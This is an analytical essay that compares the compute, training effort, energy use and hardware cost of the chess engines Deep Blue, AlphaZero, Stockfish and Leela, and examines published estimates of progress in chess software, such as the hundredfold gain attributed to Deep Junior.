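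A factor of two is surprisingly small, given that AlphaZero performed hundreds of times more operations than Stockfish when they played, and there are reasons to treat it cautiously. Hippke limited the number of nodes Stockfish could search on a modern machine and used benchmark ratings in MIPS to convert the results to older machines. He put the error in these compute estimates at perhaps 20% and certainly below 50%, so errors in both programs' figures could account for much of a twofold difference. He gives only the result for Leela and doesn't name the network.

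A Pentium could do at most about one floating-point operation per cycle, or 200 million per second. A network with 20 blocks of 256 filters would need at least 15 seconds per evaluation, so it could complete at most 12 in a three-minute move. The smallest network, with 6 blocks of 64 filters, could complete about 640.

Stockfish's posted speeds on 75 and 150 MHz Pentiums suggest that it would search 7,500 to 16,500 nodes per second at 200 MHz. With half of that compute, it would search about 0.7 to 1.5 million nodes in three minutes. To match it, the larger network would need each of its nodes to be worth more than 50,000 of Stockfish's, roughly a hundred times the ratio Jon Mike measured. The smallest network would need a ratio of about 1,100 to 2,300, which is less far-fetched, though a smaller network also plays worse per node.

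Hippke's result is therefore plausible only for a small network, or for a conversion that overstates the Pentium's speed at neural-network arithmetic. A conversion based on MIPS ratings could easily do this, because newer processors have vector instructions that speed up a network far more than the benchmark. Hippke found that Leela scaled down to slow processors considerably worse than Stockfish did, and warned that older machines might be unable to run some networks at all.

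## Training and tuning compute behind each engine

AlphaZero performed 172 trillion operations per second while playing. Before its first match, DeepMind ran thousands of TPUs for nine hours to train the network. This training compute is part of what it takes to produce a strong player, though not of the compute needed to play one more game. Hernandez and Brown measured training compute because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the compute needed to run them.

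If AlphaZero's training counts, the years of tuning behind Deep Blue and Stockfish should count too. That tuning is harder to measure, and part of the work on Stockfish was done in another project.

### AlphaZero's nine hours

AlphaZero's training had two parts that ran side by side. On 5,000 first-generation TPUs, the program played 44 million games against itself. A smaller group of second-generation TPUs used those games to adjust the network's weights. Multiplying the first group's size, running time and peak speed gives a ceiling:

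5,000 TPUs × 32,400 seconds × 92 trillion operations per second = 1.5 × 10²² operations

The true total depends on utilization. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute behind well-known AI systems, usually assumes 33% for GPUs when no better estimate is available. At 33% utilization, AlphaZero's self-play took 4.9 × 10²¹ operations.

Figures in the preprint by Silver and colleagues allow a better estimate. During training, each move took 800 simulations and 40 milliseconds, or 20,000 simulations per second. In the match, four TPUs searched 80,000 positions per second, which is also 20,000 per TPU. Each training move therefore seems to have occupied one TPU for 40 milliseconds. At that rate, 5,000 TPUs would have made 4.05 billion moves in nine hours, an average of 92 moves in each of the 44 million games, or 46 for each side.

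This is a believable length for a chess game. If two TPUs had shared each move, games would have averaged only 23 moves a side. The same calculation gives 112 moves per game for shogi (Japanese chess) and 146 for Go, which are also reasonable. The total for chess is then

4.05 billion moves × 800 evaluations × 2.87 billion operations = 9.3 × 10²¹ operations

or 62% of the peak. OpenAI's default assumption would have given about half as much.

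To adjust the weights, the second group of TPUs processed 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions. Each position needs about three times the operations of an ordinary evaluation, because the program also has to work out how to change every weight. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 0.3% of the number used in self-play.

The AlphaZero preprint lists 64 TPUs in this second group, and the *Science* article by Silver and colleagues lists 16. Both may describe the same machines, since a second-generation board carries four chips and 16 boards would hold 64. Sixteen single chips, with a peak of about 45 trillion FLOP per second each, could not have done the work in nine hours. The difference hardly affects the total.

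A strict FLOP count of AlphaZero's training would include the weight adjustments but leave out almost everything else, because self-play, like match play, must have used mostly 8-bit integers.

### A published figure that belongs to Go

AlphaZero's training total has to be derived from other figures, because OpenAI's survey doesn't list it. The survey lists the image classifier AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 1,740 petaflop/s-days. According to Hernandez and Brown, AlphaZero used 4.4 times less than AlphaGo Zero, which gives 395 petaflop/s-days, or 3.4 × 10²² operations.

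This is more than twice what 5,000 TPUs could have done in nine hours at full speed, so it cannot be the chess run. Hernandez and Brown were comparing Go programs, and the preprint gives 34 hours for AlphaZero's training in Go. A Go board has 361 points to evaluate instead of 64 squares, so each evaluation takes about 16 billion operations. Counting moves and simulations as before gives 4.0 × 10²² operations for Go, 16% above the reconstructed figure. That is closer than one could expect, since OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. Using 3.4 × 10²² for chess overstates the training compute by a factor of almost four.

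### Spreading the training over games

In DeepMind's first match, each program had one minute per move. In a game of 60 moves a side, AlphaZero would compute for an hour and perform 8.3 × 10¹⁷ operations at the preprint's speed. The training run used as much compute as 11,250 such games. Dividing the 45,000 TPU-hours of training by the four TPU-hours per game gives the same result without any assumption about operations.

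| Games played | Training per game (operations) | Training and play per game | Multiple of playing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one match) | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9.4 × 10¹⁹ | 114 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| 11,250 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.01 |

Longer games use more compute, so fewer of them are needed to equal the compute used in training. With the time limit of the *Science* match, three hours plus 15 seconds per move, a 60-move game could use up to 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations, and about 4,600 such games would equal the training compute.

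AlphaZero belongs near the top of the table because DeepMind never released it and its published matches include at most a few thousand games. The bottom row better describes a network like Leela's, which anyone can download.

The comparison with Stockfish depends heavily on the choice of row. At 4,000 instructions per Stockfish node, AlphaZero did about 820 operations for every Stockfish instruction in the first match. Spreading AlphaZero's training compute over the 100 games raises the ratio to about 93,000. This second ratio is unfair because it counts AlphaZero's preparation but not Stockfish's.

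### Deep Blue's advisers and Stockfish's volunteers

Deep Blue's team set most of its evaluation weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and used software tools to check and adjust some of them. The computer time this took is unknown, but a generous upper limit is a full year of tests on the complete machine at its match speed. Counting each position as 40,000 instructions, that would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁰ instructions, less than 2% of AlphaZero's training compute.

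The grandmasters' time and the years of chip design cannot sensibly be converted into operations. The effort per game was also large, since the 1997 machine played only six games against Kasparov.

Stockfish's developers tune it by playing games on volunteers' computers. A developer submits a change to a system called Fishtest, and each volunteer's machine downloads the current and modified versions, compiles them, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. A single test can take tens of thousands of games because most improvements are tiny. A gain of 2 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. If 64% of games are drawn, the average score over 40,000 games has a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, so the gain is barely detectable even with that many games.

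Fishtest also tunes numerical parameters in the program, such as how much to reduce the search of an unpromising move. Fishtest's *Creating my first test* explains how developers set up this tuning with a method called SPSA. In each round, Fishtest shifts all the chosen parameters slightly up or down at once, plays a short match, and moves them towards the values that did better. A round therefore takes the same number of games for fifty parameters as for one.

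By November 2026, volunteers' machines had played more than 10.3 billion test games for Stockfish, using over 20,900 years of processor time, or about 64 seconds per game. If each of those years means one core running for a year, the total is 2.0 × 10²¹ instructions at 3 billion instructions per second, or 4.2 × 10²¹ at 6.3 billion, roughly the top speed of the Intel server core in the SPEC tests. Stockfish's testing has therefore taken between a fifth and a half as many instructions as AlphaZero's chess training took operations.

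Fishtest's total includes 13 years of work and every change that failed its test, whereas the estimate for AlphaZero covers one successful run. Tanksley and Wunsch point out that failed models added to DeepMind's costs, and the *Science* article mentions several independent training runs that reached similar strength. Hernandez and Brown list the same omission among the limitations of their own method. However, the Stockfish that AlphaZero beat dates from 2016, so most of the testing since then is irrelevant to that match.

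### Leela's games in Stockfish's network

Fishtest's total also leaves out the data used to train Stockfish's network. According to their 2021 announcement, the developers trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. For Stockfish 18, they used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. They trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with "a strong Leela net".

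The announcement doesn't name the Leela network used for rescoring, but if it was the size of BT4 and evaluated each position once, rescoring alone would take 2.9 × 10²¹ operations for 200 billion positions. All of Fishtest's games took about as many.

The games behind such data cost far more. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) identifies self-play as the main bottleneck in training programs like AlphaZero, and describes how Leela's project avoids the need for a large cluster by having volunteers generate the games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the size of one dataset, with 500 million games from mid-2023 to mid-2024 and roughly 200 positions in each. The program searched 600 nodes per move with a network of about 100 million parameters. If a network of this kind applies each parameter once per square, an evaluation takes about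 12.8 billion operations, and the dataset took

500 million games × 200 positions × 600 nodes × 12.8 billion operations = 7.7 × 10²³ operations

This is about 80 times the compute used for AlphaZero's chess training. It is an upper estimate, because the search can reuse stored evaluations and some parameters don't apply to every square, but a tenth of it would still be eight times AlphaZero's total.

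By June 2025, Leela's volunteers had generated more than 2.5 billion games, at about a million a day. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026) reposts the developers' April report of interruptions to this work since January, when a storage server went offline during a data-centre move. The team had also tried putting BT4 back into the self-play loop, but each attempt only brought BT4 back to its earlier strength. A complete account of Leela's training compute would include those attempts.

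Leela's networks learned from the same games, so attributing all of this compute to both programs would count it twice. Attributing none of it to Stockfish is reasonable for someone who wants to build a similar engine now, since the data are public. But that would misrepresent how Stockfish became so strong, because its developers called Leela's data "essential" when they announced Stockfish 17. Some of the improvement since Stockfish 8 that looks like better software came from a very large amount of computing on other people's GPUs.

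In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on stored self-play games and added more than 100 Elo to Leela's strength. The training run needed no new games, so its compute looks small beside AlphaZero's, but that comparison leaves out the compute used earlier to generate the stored games.

### The eightfold gain over AlphaGo Zero

Hernandez and Brown's only estimate for a board game is that AlphaZero needed 8 times less training compute than AlphaGo Zero to play equally well. It concerns Go, and combines two factors:

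4.4 × (700,000 ÷ 390,000) = 7.9

The first factor is the reduction in total training compute. The second reflects the finding that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

The estimate's weak point is the word "matched", because AlphaGo Zero had two versions, one trained for three days and a larger one trained for 40. DeepMind's training graphs show AlphaZero overtaking the three-day version. But OpenAI's figure of 1,740 petaflop/s-days almost certainly belongs to the 40-day version, because fitting that much computing into three days would take about 6,300 first-generation TPUs running at peak speed. If so, the estimate divides the compute used to train the stronger version by the compute AlphaZero needed to match the weaker one. Three days on the same hardware would have used at most 3/40 of the compute, and AlphaZero would then have needed more compute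 than the version it matched.

The length of AlphaZero's run is also uncertain. The preprint gives 34 hours for Go and the *Science* article gives 13 days, with the same number of steps and self-play TPUs. The longer time would raise AlphaZero's compute about ninefold, which alone would cancel the gain. Hernandez and Brown cautioned that the Go result covers a short period and the work of one research group. It should be treated as a historical estimate, not as a rate of progress for chess.

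*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) takes a more careful approach. It introduces the Go program KataGo and compares it with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. It measures each program's training compute by the number of network evaluations in self-play, adjusted for network size, and measures strength through games against saved versions of Leela Zero. KataGo needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same strength, although the paper calls its compute figures for Leela Zero "highly approximate". AlphaZero's chess training took about 3.2 trillion network evaluations, a count that doesn't depend on the chip or its precision.

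### Buying strength with training or with search

Training and search can partly replace each other, which is the best argument for counting them together. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network of 6.32 million parameters that trained for 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours, compared with AlphaZero's 45,000 TPU-hours. The project used only 64 searches per move when tracking the network's progress, to limit the compute needed for testing. It found that a larger search improved the network's moves without further training, so the network's rating depends on how much it searches as well as how long it trained.

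A program that uses T operations for training and R operations per game averages T/G + R operations per game over G games. Suppose that doubling AlphaZero's training let it reach the same strength with half the search. The extra training would take 9.3 × 10²¹ operations and save 4.1 × 10¹⁷ per game, so the program with more training would use less compute overall only if it played more than about 22,500 games.

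*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trains networks to play without any search. It reports that AlphaZero learned from 44 million games and its own largest models from only 10 million, but Stockfish first had to evaluate the positions in those 10 million games, which took additional compute. The paper also tests a later AlphaZero with one evaluation per move, with one for every legal move, and with a search of 400 simulations. All three players share the same training compute, but the compute they use per move differs by a factor of up to 400.

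## The same machines in energy and in dollars

Comparing the machines by energy requires only their power draw, their node rates and a decision about which parts of each computer to include. For Deep Blue, that decision changes the result by a factor of 8 to 17.

### Deep Blue's chips and their hosts

Hsu gives the power of one chess chip as about one watt. A chip that is always busy searches 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so each position takes 0.4 to 0.5 microjoules (millionths of a joule). The match average was much worse. If all 480 chips drew their full watt while searching 126 million positions per second between them, each position took

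480 watts ÷ 126 million positions per second = 3.8 microjoules

This probably overstates what the chips used. They were CMOS circuits, which use most of their power when they switch, and an idle chip switches less. If idle chips had drawn nothing, the figure would have stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 microjoules, and the whole set would have drawn 50 to 63 watts. The true figure is in between, since a chip's clock normally keeps running while the chip is idle.

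Neither figure includes the host computers, which the chips needed in order to play. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue II* describes 30 processors in two towers, and Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* identifies them as "thin" nodes, a compact type of RS/6000 SP processor unit. IBM's site-planning guide for the SP lists how many watts a customer should allow for each part. The table applies that list to Deep Blue, assuming four memory cards and one small disk in each node and one switch in each tower. It uses the wattage for a 160 MHz node, a slightly newer model than Deep Blue's.

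| Part | Number | Watts each | Total watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin node | 30 | 135 | 4,050 |
| Memory card | 120 | 11.5 | 1,380 |
| Disk | 30 | 8.9 | 267 |
| Expansion slot holding a chess card | 60 | 46 | 2,760 |
| Switch | 2 | 167 | 334 |
| Empty frame | 2 | 41 | 82 |
| Total | | | 8,873 |

The same guide lists a maximum of 6,714 watts for a full 16-node frame. Two such frames with every slot and disk bay in use would need 13.4 kilowatts, so 8.9 kilowatts for a partly filled pair is reasonable.

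The guide is meant to help customers size their wiring and air conditioning, so the machine probably drew less than this. Jouppi and colleagues report that their server with four TPUs had a design power of 861 watts but drew 384 when busy, or 45%. An ordinary server with two Intel processors drew 455 of its 504 watts, or 90%. Applying those percentages to Deep Blue gives roughly 4,000 to 8,000 watts, or 32 to 63 microjoules per position at the match average.

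The chess chips searched more than 99% of the positions but used only 6% to 12% of the power. *Searching for Deep Blue* (Halfhill, 1997) lists the host processor at 30 watts, less than a quarter of IBM's allowance for a thin node. Most of the remaining power went to circuit boards, memory, switches and power supplies. A calculation from chip specifications would leave this power out.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish on servers of the same period

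The servers that Jouppi and colleagues measured date from 2015 and are good stand-ins for the machines in DeepMind's matches. Their TPU server has four first-generation TPUs, like AlphaZero's machine, but 36 processor cores instead of 44. It draws 384 watts, so at AlphaZero's speed of 60,000 positions per second it would use 6.4 millijoules (thousandths of a joule) per position.

The same paper reports 118 watts per TPU, including a share of the host, for a network that is almost certainly AlphaGo's. At that rate, four TPUs would draw 472 watts, and AlphaZero would use 7.9 millijoules per position. The paper doesn't explain the difference between its two power figures. The 118-watt figure may be closer to AlphaZero's consumption because its network is so similar to AlphaGo's.

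At the two-processor server's 455 watts and the match speed of 60 million nodes per second, Stockfish uses 7.6 microjoules per node. The server has 36 cores but Stockfish had 44, and scaling the power up to match raises this to 9.3 microjoules. The newer 16-core AMD 5950X uses much less energy per node. It searches 71 million nodes per second with Stockfish 8, which at AMD's power rating of 105 watts is 1.5 microjoules per node, though this covers the chip alone and the processor can draw more than its rating.

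| Machine and equipment included | Watts | Microjoules per node | Kilojoules per three-minute move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess chips only | 480 | 3.8 | 86 |
| Deep Blue, with hosts | 4,000–8,000 | 32–63 | 720–1,440 |
| AlphaZero, TPUs only | 160 | 2,700 | 29 |
| AlphaZero, whole server | 384–472 | 6,400–7,900 | 69–85 |
| Stockfish, whole server | 455–556 | 7.6–9.3 | 82–100 |
| Stockfish 8, AMD 5950X chip only | 105 | 1.5 | 19 |

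Deep Blue's chips and AlphaZero's server used nearly the same energy per move, although Deep Blue searched about 2,100 times as many positions. The energy for a move is power multiplied by time, and both machines drew about half a kilowatt for three minutes, which comes to about 90 kilojoules. Stockfish's server used about the same amount. The similarity is therefore not evidence of a general law relating the number of positions searched to the energy used on each.

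The agreement also depends on leaving out Deep Blue's hosts while including AlphaZero's. Deep Blue used 8 to 21 times as much energy per move as AlphaZero if both machines' hosts are counted, and its chips alone used three times as much as the TPUs. AlphaZero's search may have worked its host harder than the network that Jouppi and colleagues measured. But even with all 44 cores fully busy, the server would draw about 716 watts, and Deep Blue would still have used more than five times as much energy per move.

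These figures cover only the program's own thinking time. A machine that also searches during the opponent's turn uses roughly twice as much energy per move. The TPU server drew 290 watts even when idle, so waiting three minutes would take 52 kilojoules, three-quarters of the lower figure for searching. At a tenth of its full load, a TPU still used 88% of its full power, so halving a program's arithmetic on that chip would cut its energy by far less than half.

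The two 2015 servers also allow a rough estimate of the energy used per operation. AlphaZero ran 172 trillion operations per second at 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and Stockfish ran 240 billion instructions per second at about 1,900 picojoules each. Much of this difference, a factor of more than 800, comes from fetching, decoding and scheduling each instruction on an ordinary processor, whereas one TPU instruction starts thousands of multiplications. The TPU also passes numbers directly from one multiplier to the next, because reading them from a large memory would take much more energy than the arithmetic.

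Lower precision also contributes to the TPU's low figure. According to estimates that Jouppi and colleagues cite, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an 8-bit addition takes a thirteenth. Other things being equal, Leela therefore uses more energy per operation when it runs in 16-bit floating point than it would in 8-bit integers, a difference that a count of operations doesn't show.

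### How chip manufacturing enters the comparison

Deep Blue's chips and AlphaZero's TPUs also came from different generations of manufacturing technology. Hsu's chess chip used a 0.6-micron process and ran at 5 volts. The TPU used a 28-nanometre process, with features nominally about a twentieth as wide. The chess chip was behind the best technology even in 1997, when Intel's Pentium II used a 0.35-micron process and Deep Blue's own host processors used a 0.27-micron one, according to Halfhill.

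Smaller transistors need less energy for each switch:

energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance, the amount of charge a circuit stores per volt, falls roughly in proportion to the width of the circuit's features. Smaller circuits also run at lower voltages, which has an even larger effect because energy depends on the square of the voltage. The table uses these relationships to scale the chess chip's energy to later processes, with a typical voltage for each.

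| Process | Voltage | Energy per switch, relative to Deep Blue's chip | Nanojoules per position for a busy chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 micron | 5 | 1 | 450 |
| 0.35 micron | 3.3 | 1/4 | 110 |
| 0.18 micron | 1.8 | 1/26 | 18 |
| 28 nanometres | 0.9 | 1/660 | 0.7 |

If Deep Blue's chess chips had been made with the TPU's manufacturing process, they would have used about 130 joules per move instead of 86 kilojoules. AlphaZero's TPUs used a third as much energy as the actual chips, but about 220 times as much as the chips would have used on the newer process.

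A serious adjustment would need much more information than the table contains. Transistors made with recent processes leak current even when they aren't switching. The energy used by wires and memory doesn't always fall as fast as the energy used by logic, and names such as "28 nanometres" no longer correspond to one physical width. So the factor of 660 could easily be several times too high or too low. It also can't be applied to Deep Blue's hosts, because fans, disks and power supplies don't shrink with transistors.

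The adjustment also depends on whether it keeps the 1997 chip design or allows a new one. Hsu estimated that a new chip on a 0.35-micron process could search about 30 million positions per second, 12 to 15 times as many as the 1997 chip. Features 1.7 times smaller would normally make a circuit only about 1.7 times faster, so most of the improvement would have come from the redesign. Hsu had avoided a more ambitious design before the match because he considered it too risky in the time available.

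Hsu also thought that a single 0.18-micron chip with four chess processors could exceed the sustained speed of the whole 1997 machine. At the table's 18 nanojoules per position, searching 200 million positions per second would take 3.6 watts. The chess would be the same, but the new chip would use far less energy per position than the original chips.

Running the same program on both generations of ordinary processors is a simpler way to separate hardware from software. Scaled from its posted speed on a 500 MHz Pentium III, Stockfish 8 would search about 76,000 nodes per second on a 300 MHz Pentium II. Halfhill lists that processor at 43 watts, so each node would take about 560 microjoules, compared with 1.5 microjoules on the AMD 5950X. Because the program is the same, the whole reduction, about 380-fold, comes from hardware. Part of it is due to better processor design and would not carry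 over to a chess chip.

An energy figure for algorithmic progress should therefore compare the old and new programs on the same hardware. Measuring each on the hardware of its own time would also count improvements in chips as algorithmic progress.

### What a machine costs

Deep Blue's cost depends on what one counts. The purchase price covers the SP and the chess cards. The project cost also includes years of salaries and perhaps non-computing expenses, such as Kasparov's $400,000 loser's prize. Converting either figure to a cost per move requires assumptions about how long the machine would last and how much it would be used.

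Suppose Deep Blue's hardware cost $1 million, a round figure chosen only for illustration. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is $22.83 an hour, or $1.14 for a three-minute move and $91 for a four-hour game. If the full price is instead divided among the six games the machine played against Kasparov in 1997, each game costs about $167,000, or about 1,800 times as much. That ratio would be the same at any purchase price.

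Electricity hardly matters by comparison. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the whole machine would use 2 to 4 cents' worth per move.

Development costs are harder to assign. IndustryWeek points out that IBM had not developed the SP to beat Kasparov, and that more than 2,800 sites were using similar systems. Its design cost was therefore spread over thousands of customers, and little of it belongs to chess. The first version of the chess chip, by contrast, took three years to design, and the team needed only a few hundred chips, so each one carried a large share of the design cost. Hsu later set out to build a chess chip for consumers, which could have spread that cost over far more units.

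The purchase price also includes capacity that chess did not use. Halfhill notes that the SP's processors were designed for floating-point work, which chess programs hardly use. Each processor scored 6.5 on a standard integer benchmark, while a 300 MHz Pentium II that sold for $1,981 scored 11.6. By that measure, 17 Pentium IIs, costing about $34,000, would have matched the integer speed of all 30 host processors. That figure excludes memory, the network and the chess cards, so it isn't an estimate of Deep Blue's price.

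### A price for TPUs that Google did not sell

Google did not sell its first-generation TPUs, so any price for AlphaZero's hardware has to be estimated. Jouppi and colleagues say they could not publish what Google paid for its chips, and use power as a proxy for the total cost of ownership. By this proxy, the TPU server would cost 1.7 times as much as the ordinary Intel server if one uses design power, but 16% less if one uses measured power. Design power is the better guide to the cost of building a data centre, because the building must be able to supply the maximum, while measured power better reflects the electricity bill.

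The dollar figures are based on the prices of substitutes available on the market. The Titan V, a graphics card that DeepMind considered roughly as fast as a first-generation TPU, sold for $2,999. In 2018, Google began renting out boards of four second-generation TPUs for $6.50 an hour, or about $1.63 an hour per chip. The table applies these prices to AlphaZero's four TPUs and to the 45,000 TPU-hours of its chess training. The last row uses 96 watts per TPU, a quarter of the server's measured power.

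| Basis of the price | Three-minute move | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a Titan V for every TPU | $12,000 for four cards | $15 million for 5,000 cards |
| The same cards, spread over three years of continuous use | 2.3 cents | $5,100 |
| Renting second-generation TPUs in 2018 | 33 cents | $73,000 |
| Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.2 cents | $430 |

All four rows describe the same computing. The first is the money needed up front to repeat the training in nine hours. The second assumes that other users would pay for the cards during the rest of their three years, and leaves out the computers that hold them. The rental price is much higher than the second row because it includes those computers, the building, the staff, idle time and Google's profit, though the chips also differ. Rent is the most realistic price for someone who wants to repeat the training once.

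Comparing the rental price of AlphaZero's hardware with Deep Blue's purchase price would exaggerate how much cheaper chess computing had become. A fair comparison would use either rental prices or purchase prices for both.

### Inflation and today's prices

US consumer prices rose by about 61% between 1997 and 2020, so $1,981 for a Pentium II is equivalent to about $3,200 in 2020 dollars. The price of computing fell by a much larger factor. AMD launched the 5950X in late 2020 at $799. Per dollar of processor price, it searches about 2,300 times as many nodes per second with Stockfish 8 as the Pentium II would. Adjusting the older price for inflation raises the ratio to about 3,700.

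At the 2020 price, a Pentium II's node rate would cost 85 cents. That is a reasonable estimate of what the same search would cost on newer hardware, but it can't be used to work out what a programmer in 1997 could afford.

The cost of matching Deep Blue with modern processors varies by a factor of 26, depending on how its work is measured. Its match average of 126 million positions per second equals the node rate of 1.8 AMD 5950Xs running Stockfish 8, or about $1,400 worth of processors. But if each Deep Blue position was equivalent to 10,000 instructions, the lower of Hsu's 1998 estimates, its chips did the equivalent of 1.3 trillion instructions per second. At two instructions per cycle on each of its 16 cores, a 5950X executes about 109 billion instructions per second, so the same work would need 12 processors, costing about $9,300. At 40,000 instructions per position, it would need 46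 processors, costing about $37,000.

To measure progress in software separately from the general fall in hardware costs, one can price both programs at the same date. The choice of date still matters because some kinds of computing fell in price faster than others. A 300 MHz Pentium II performing one floating-point operation per cycle would take at least 9.6 seconds to run one evaluation by AlphaZero's network, and Stockfish 8 could search about 730,000 nodes on it in that time. In DeepMind's later match, Stockfish searched only 1,000 nodes for each position AlphaZero evaluated, on servers that drew similar amounts of power.

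The cost of an AlphaZero node relative to a Stockfish node was therefore about 700 times higher at 1997 prices than at prices from the time of the match. Economists also get different results depending on which year's prices they use when they compare living standards across decades in which people bought different goods. The right prices depend on the question. The 1997 prices are appropriate for judging whether AlphaZero's method would have been useful then, and the newer ones for choosing a program to run on a modern server.

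### The cost of chess hardware after 1997

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tracked the cost of the hardware that leading chess programs used over several decades. The cost rose until Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell. They attribute the fall to a growing preference for cheaper systems once a computer had beaten the world champion.

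To build this series, they needed a price for computing in each year. They tried published price indexes, including those of government agencies and a list compiled by computer enthusiasts, but none came close to fitting the systems whose cost and speed they knew. They estimated their own index from the reported costs of chess systems and found a rate of about 48% a year, which they describe as consistent with Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips.

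This 48% is best understood as the yearly growth in computing per dollar, which means that the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 32% a year. Their figure for Go supports this interpretation, because they describe costs as dropping by 117% a year, which is impossible for a price but makes sense as growth in computing per dollar. Over ten years, growth of 48% a year gives 50 times as much computing per dollar, whereas a price that fell by 48% a year would give almost 700 times as much.

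Stockfish 8's speed per dollar of processor price grew at a similar rate, about 39% a year, between the Pentium II and the 5950X. Over 23 years, the gap between 39% and 48% compounds to a factor of about four, which is modest considering that the 48% figure covers whole systems and the 39% figure covers just two processors.

The standard indexes may have fit badly because they assume that computing power has the same value in every field, a criticism Thompson and colleagues make of official indexes. Halfhill's benchmark figures illustrate the problem. Deep Blue's host processor was 0.56 times as fast as a Pentium II on integer work but 2.4 times as fast on floating-point work. An index based on the integer benchmark would value the processor at less than a quarter of what an index based on the floating-point benchmark would. Neither index would include the chess chips, which had no market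 price. The chess and Go indexes are also not directly comparable, because the chess index uses the price of positions and the Go index uses the price of gigaflops.

Thompson and colleagues call the costs in their chart "inferred", which suggests that they multiplied each system's speed by their index rather than plotting its actual price. If so, an error in the index would change the height of Deep Blue's peak, and the trend price per position may differ greatly from the actual cost per position on a custom chip.

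The fall in cost after 1997 is more certain. With computing per dollar growing 48% a year, a system in 2019, the last year of the data, would have had to search about 1.1 trillion positions per second to cost as much as a 1997 machine that searched 200 million. At 20% a year, it would still have had to search 11 billion. The fastest program in the earlier comparisons, Stockfish 8 on the 5950X, searched 71 million.

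The series covers only the hardware that programs used to play. After 2006 it follows entrants in the World Computer Chess Championship, where AlphaZero never competed. It therefore leaves out DeepMind's 5,000 training TPUs and the volunteers' computers used to develop Stockfish and Leela. Much of the spending on computer chess may have moved from the machines that play to the machines that prepare the programs, and a cost series that included both might not fall.

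Thompson and colleagues use the rising cost of hardware as evidence that computing power improves performance, since owners would not have kept paying for it otherwise. They acknowledge in a footnote that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, because as costs fell, programmers had less reason to check that each increase in computing power was worth its price.

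## Deep Blue against later programs on personal computers

Estimates of progress in chess software often start from Deep Blue because its date, result and speed are on record. The usual method is to find a later program that played about as well on an ordinary computer, then divide Deep Blue's compute by that program's. Estimates for the later program usually agree within a factor of a few, but published figures for Deep Blue range from 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second to 40 trillion instructions per second. The result therefore depends mainly on which Deep Blue figure an author uses.

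### The hundredfold gain from Deep Junior

In 2003 Deep Junior, a program by Amir Ban and Shay Bushinsky, drew a six-game match with Kasparov. In a draft paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon put Deep Blue at about 1.5 trillion instructions per second and Deep Junior at 0.15 trillion, and concluded that chess algorithms had become 100 times as powerful in six years. Those figures differ by only a factor of 10, but a reader who checked the draft's source found that Deep Junior's figure should have been 0.015 trillion, which gives the factor of 100.

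The misplaced decimal point also affects the conclusion. *Amending Moore's Law for Embedded Applications* (Anderson, 2004) gives the historical rate of hardware improvement as fourfold every three years, or sixteenfold in six years. A tenfold gain in software would have been slower than that, and a hundredfold gain much faster.

The draft's source was a paper by two signal-processing engineers, Mark Richards and Gary Shaw. In a related abstract, *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability*, they argue that better algorithms have contributed as much as faster hardware over long periods, and they list computer chess as one example.

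They put Deep Blue at 1.5 trillion instructions per second and Deep Junior at 15 billion, but neither number came from measuring a chess program. For Deep Blue, they cited Moravec for a range of 1 to 3 trillion and chose 1.5 trillion to keep the arithmetic simple. Deep Junior's figure was the peak speed of its server. These figures give a ratio of exactly 100, but the full range for Deep Blue gives ratios from 67 to 200.

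Anderson's slides give the same figure of 15 billion, in Dhrystone instructions, a benchmark rating. Deep Junior's server had four Pentium 4 processors at 1.9 GHz, so the rating works out to about two instructions per cycle per processor, which is probably more than Deep Junior achieved.

The slides also put Deep Blue at 40 trillion operations per second, which is Hsu's peak figure. Dividing that by 15 billion gives 2,700. Anderson and Shaw worked at the same laboratory, but their figures from the same year for the same two machines differ by a factor of 27. Anderson says the contributions of hardware and algorithms "may be difficult to quantify, even when all necessary data are available".

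| Basis for Deep Blue | Deep Blue, per second | Deep Junior, per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft as written | 1.5 trillion instructions | 0.15 trillion | 10 |
| Draft corrected | 1.5 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 100 |
| Moravec's published figure | 3 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 200 |
| Hsu, sustained | 8 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 530 |
| Hsu, peak | 40 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 2,700 |
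| Match average × 10,000 instructions | 1.3 trillion | 0.015 trillion | 84 |
| Linpack result | 11.38 billion FLOP | 15 billion instructions | 0.76 |
| Nodes, sustained | 200 million | 3 million | 67 |
| Nodes, match average | 126 million | 3 million | 42 |

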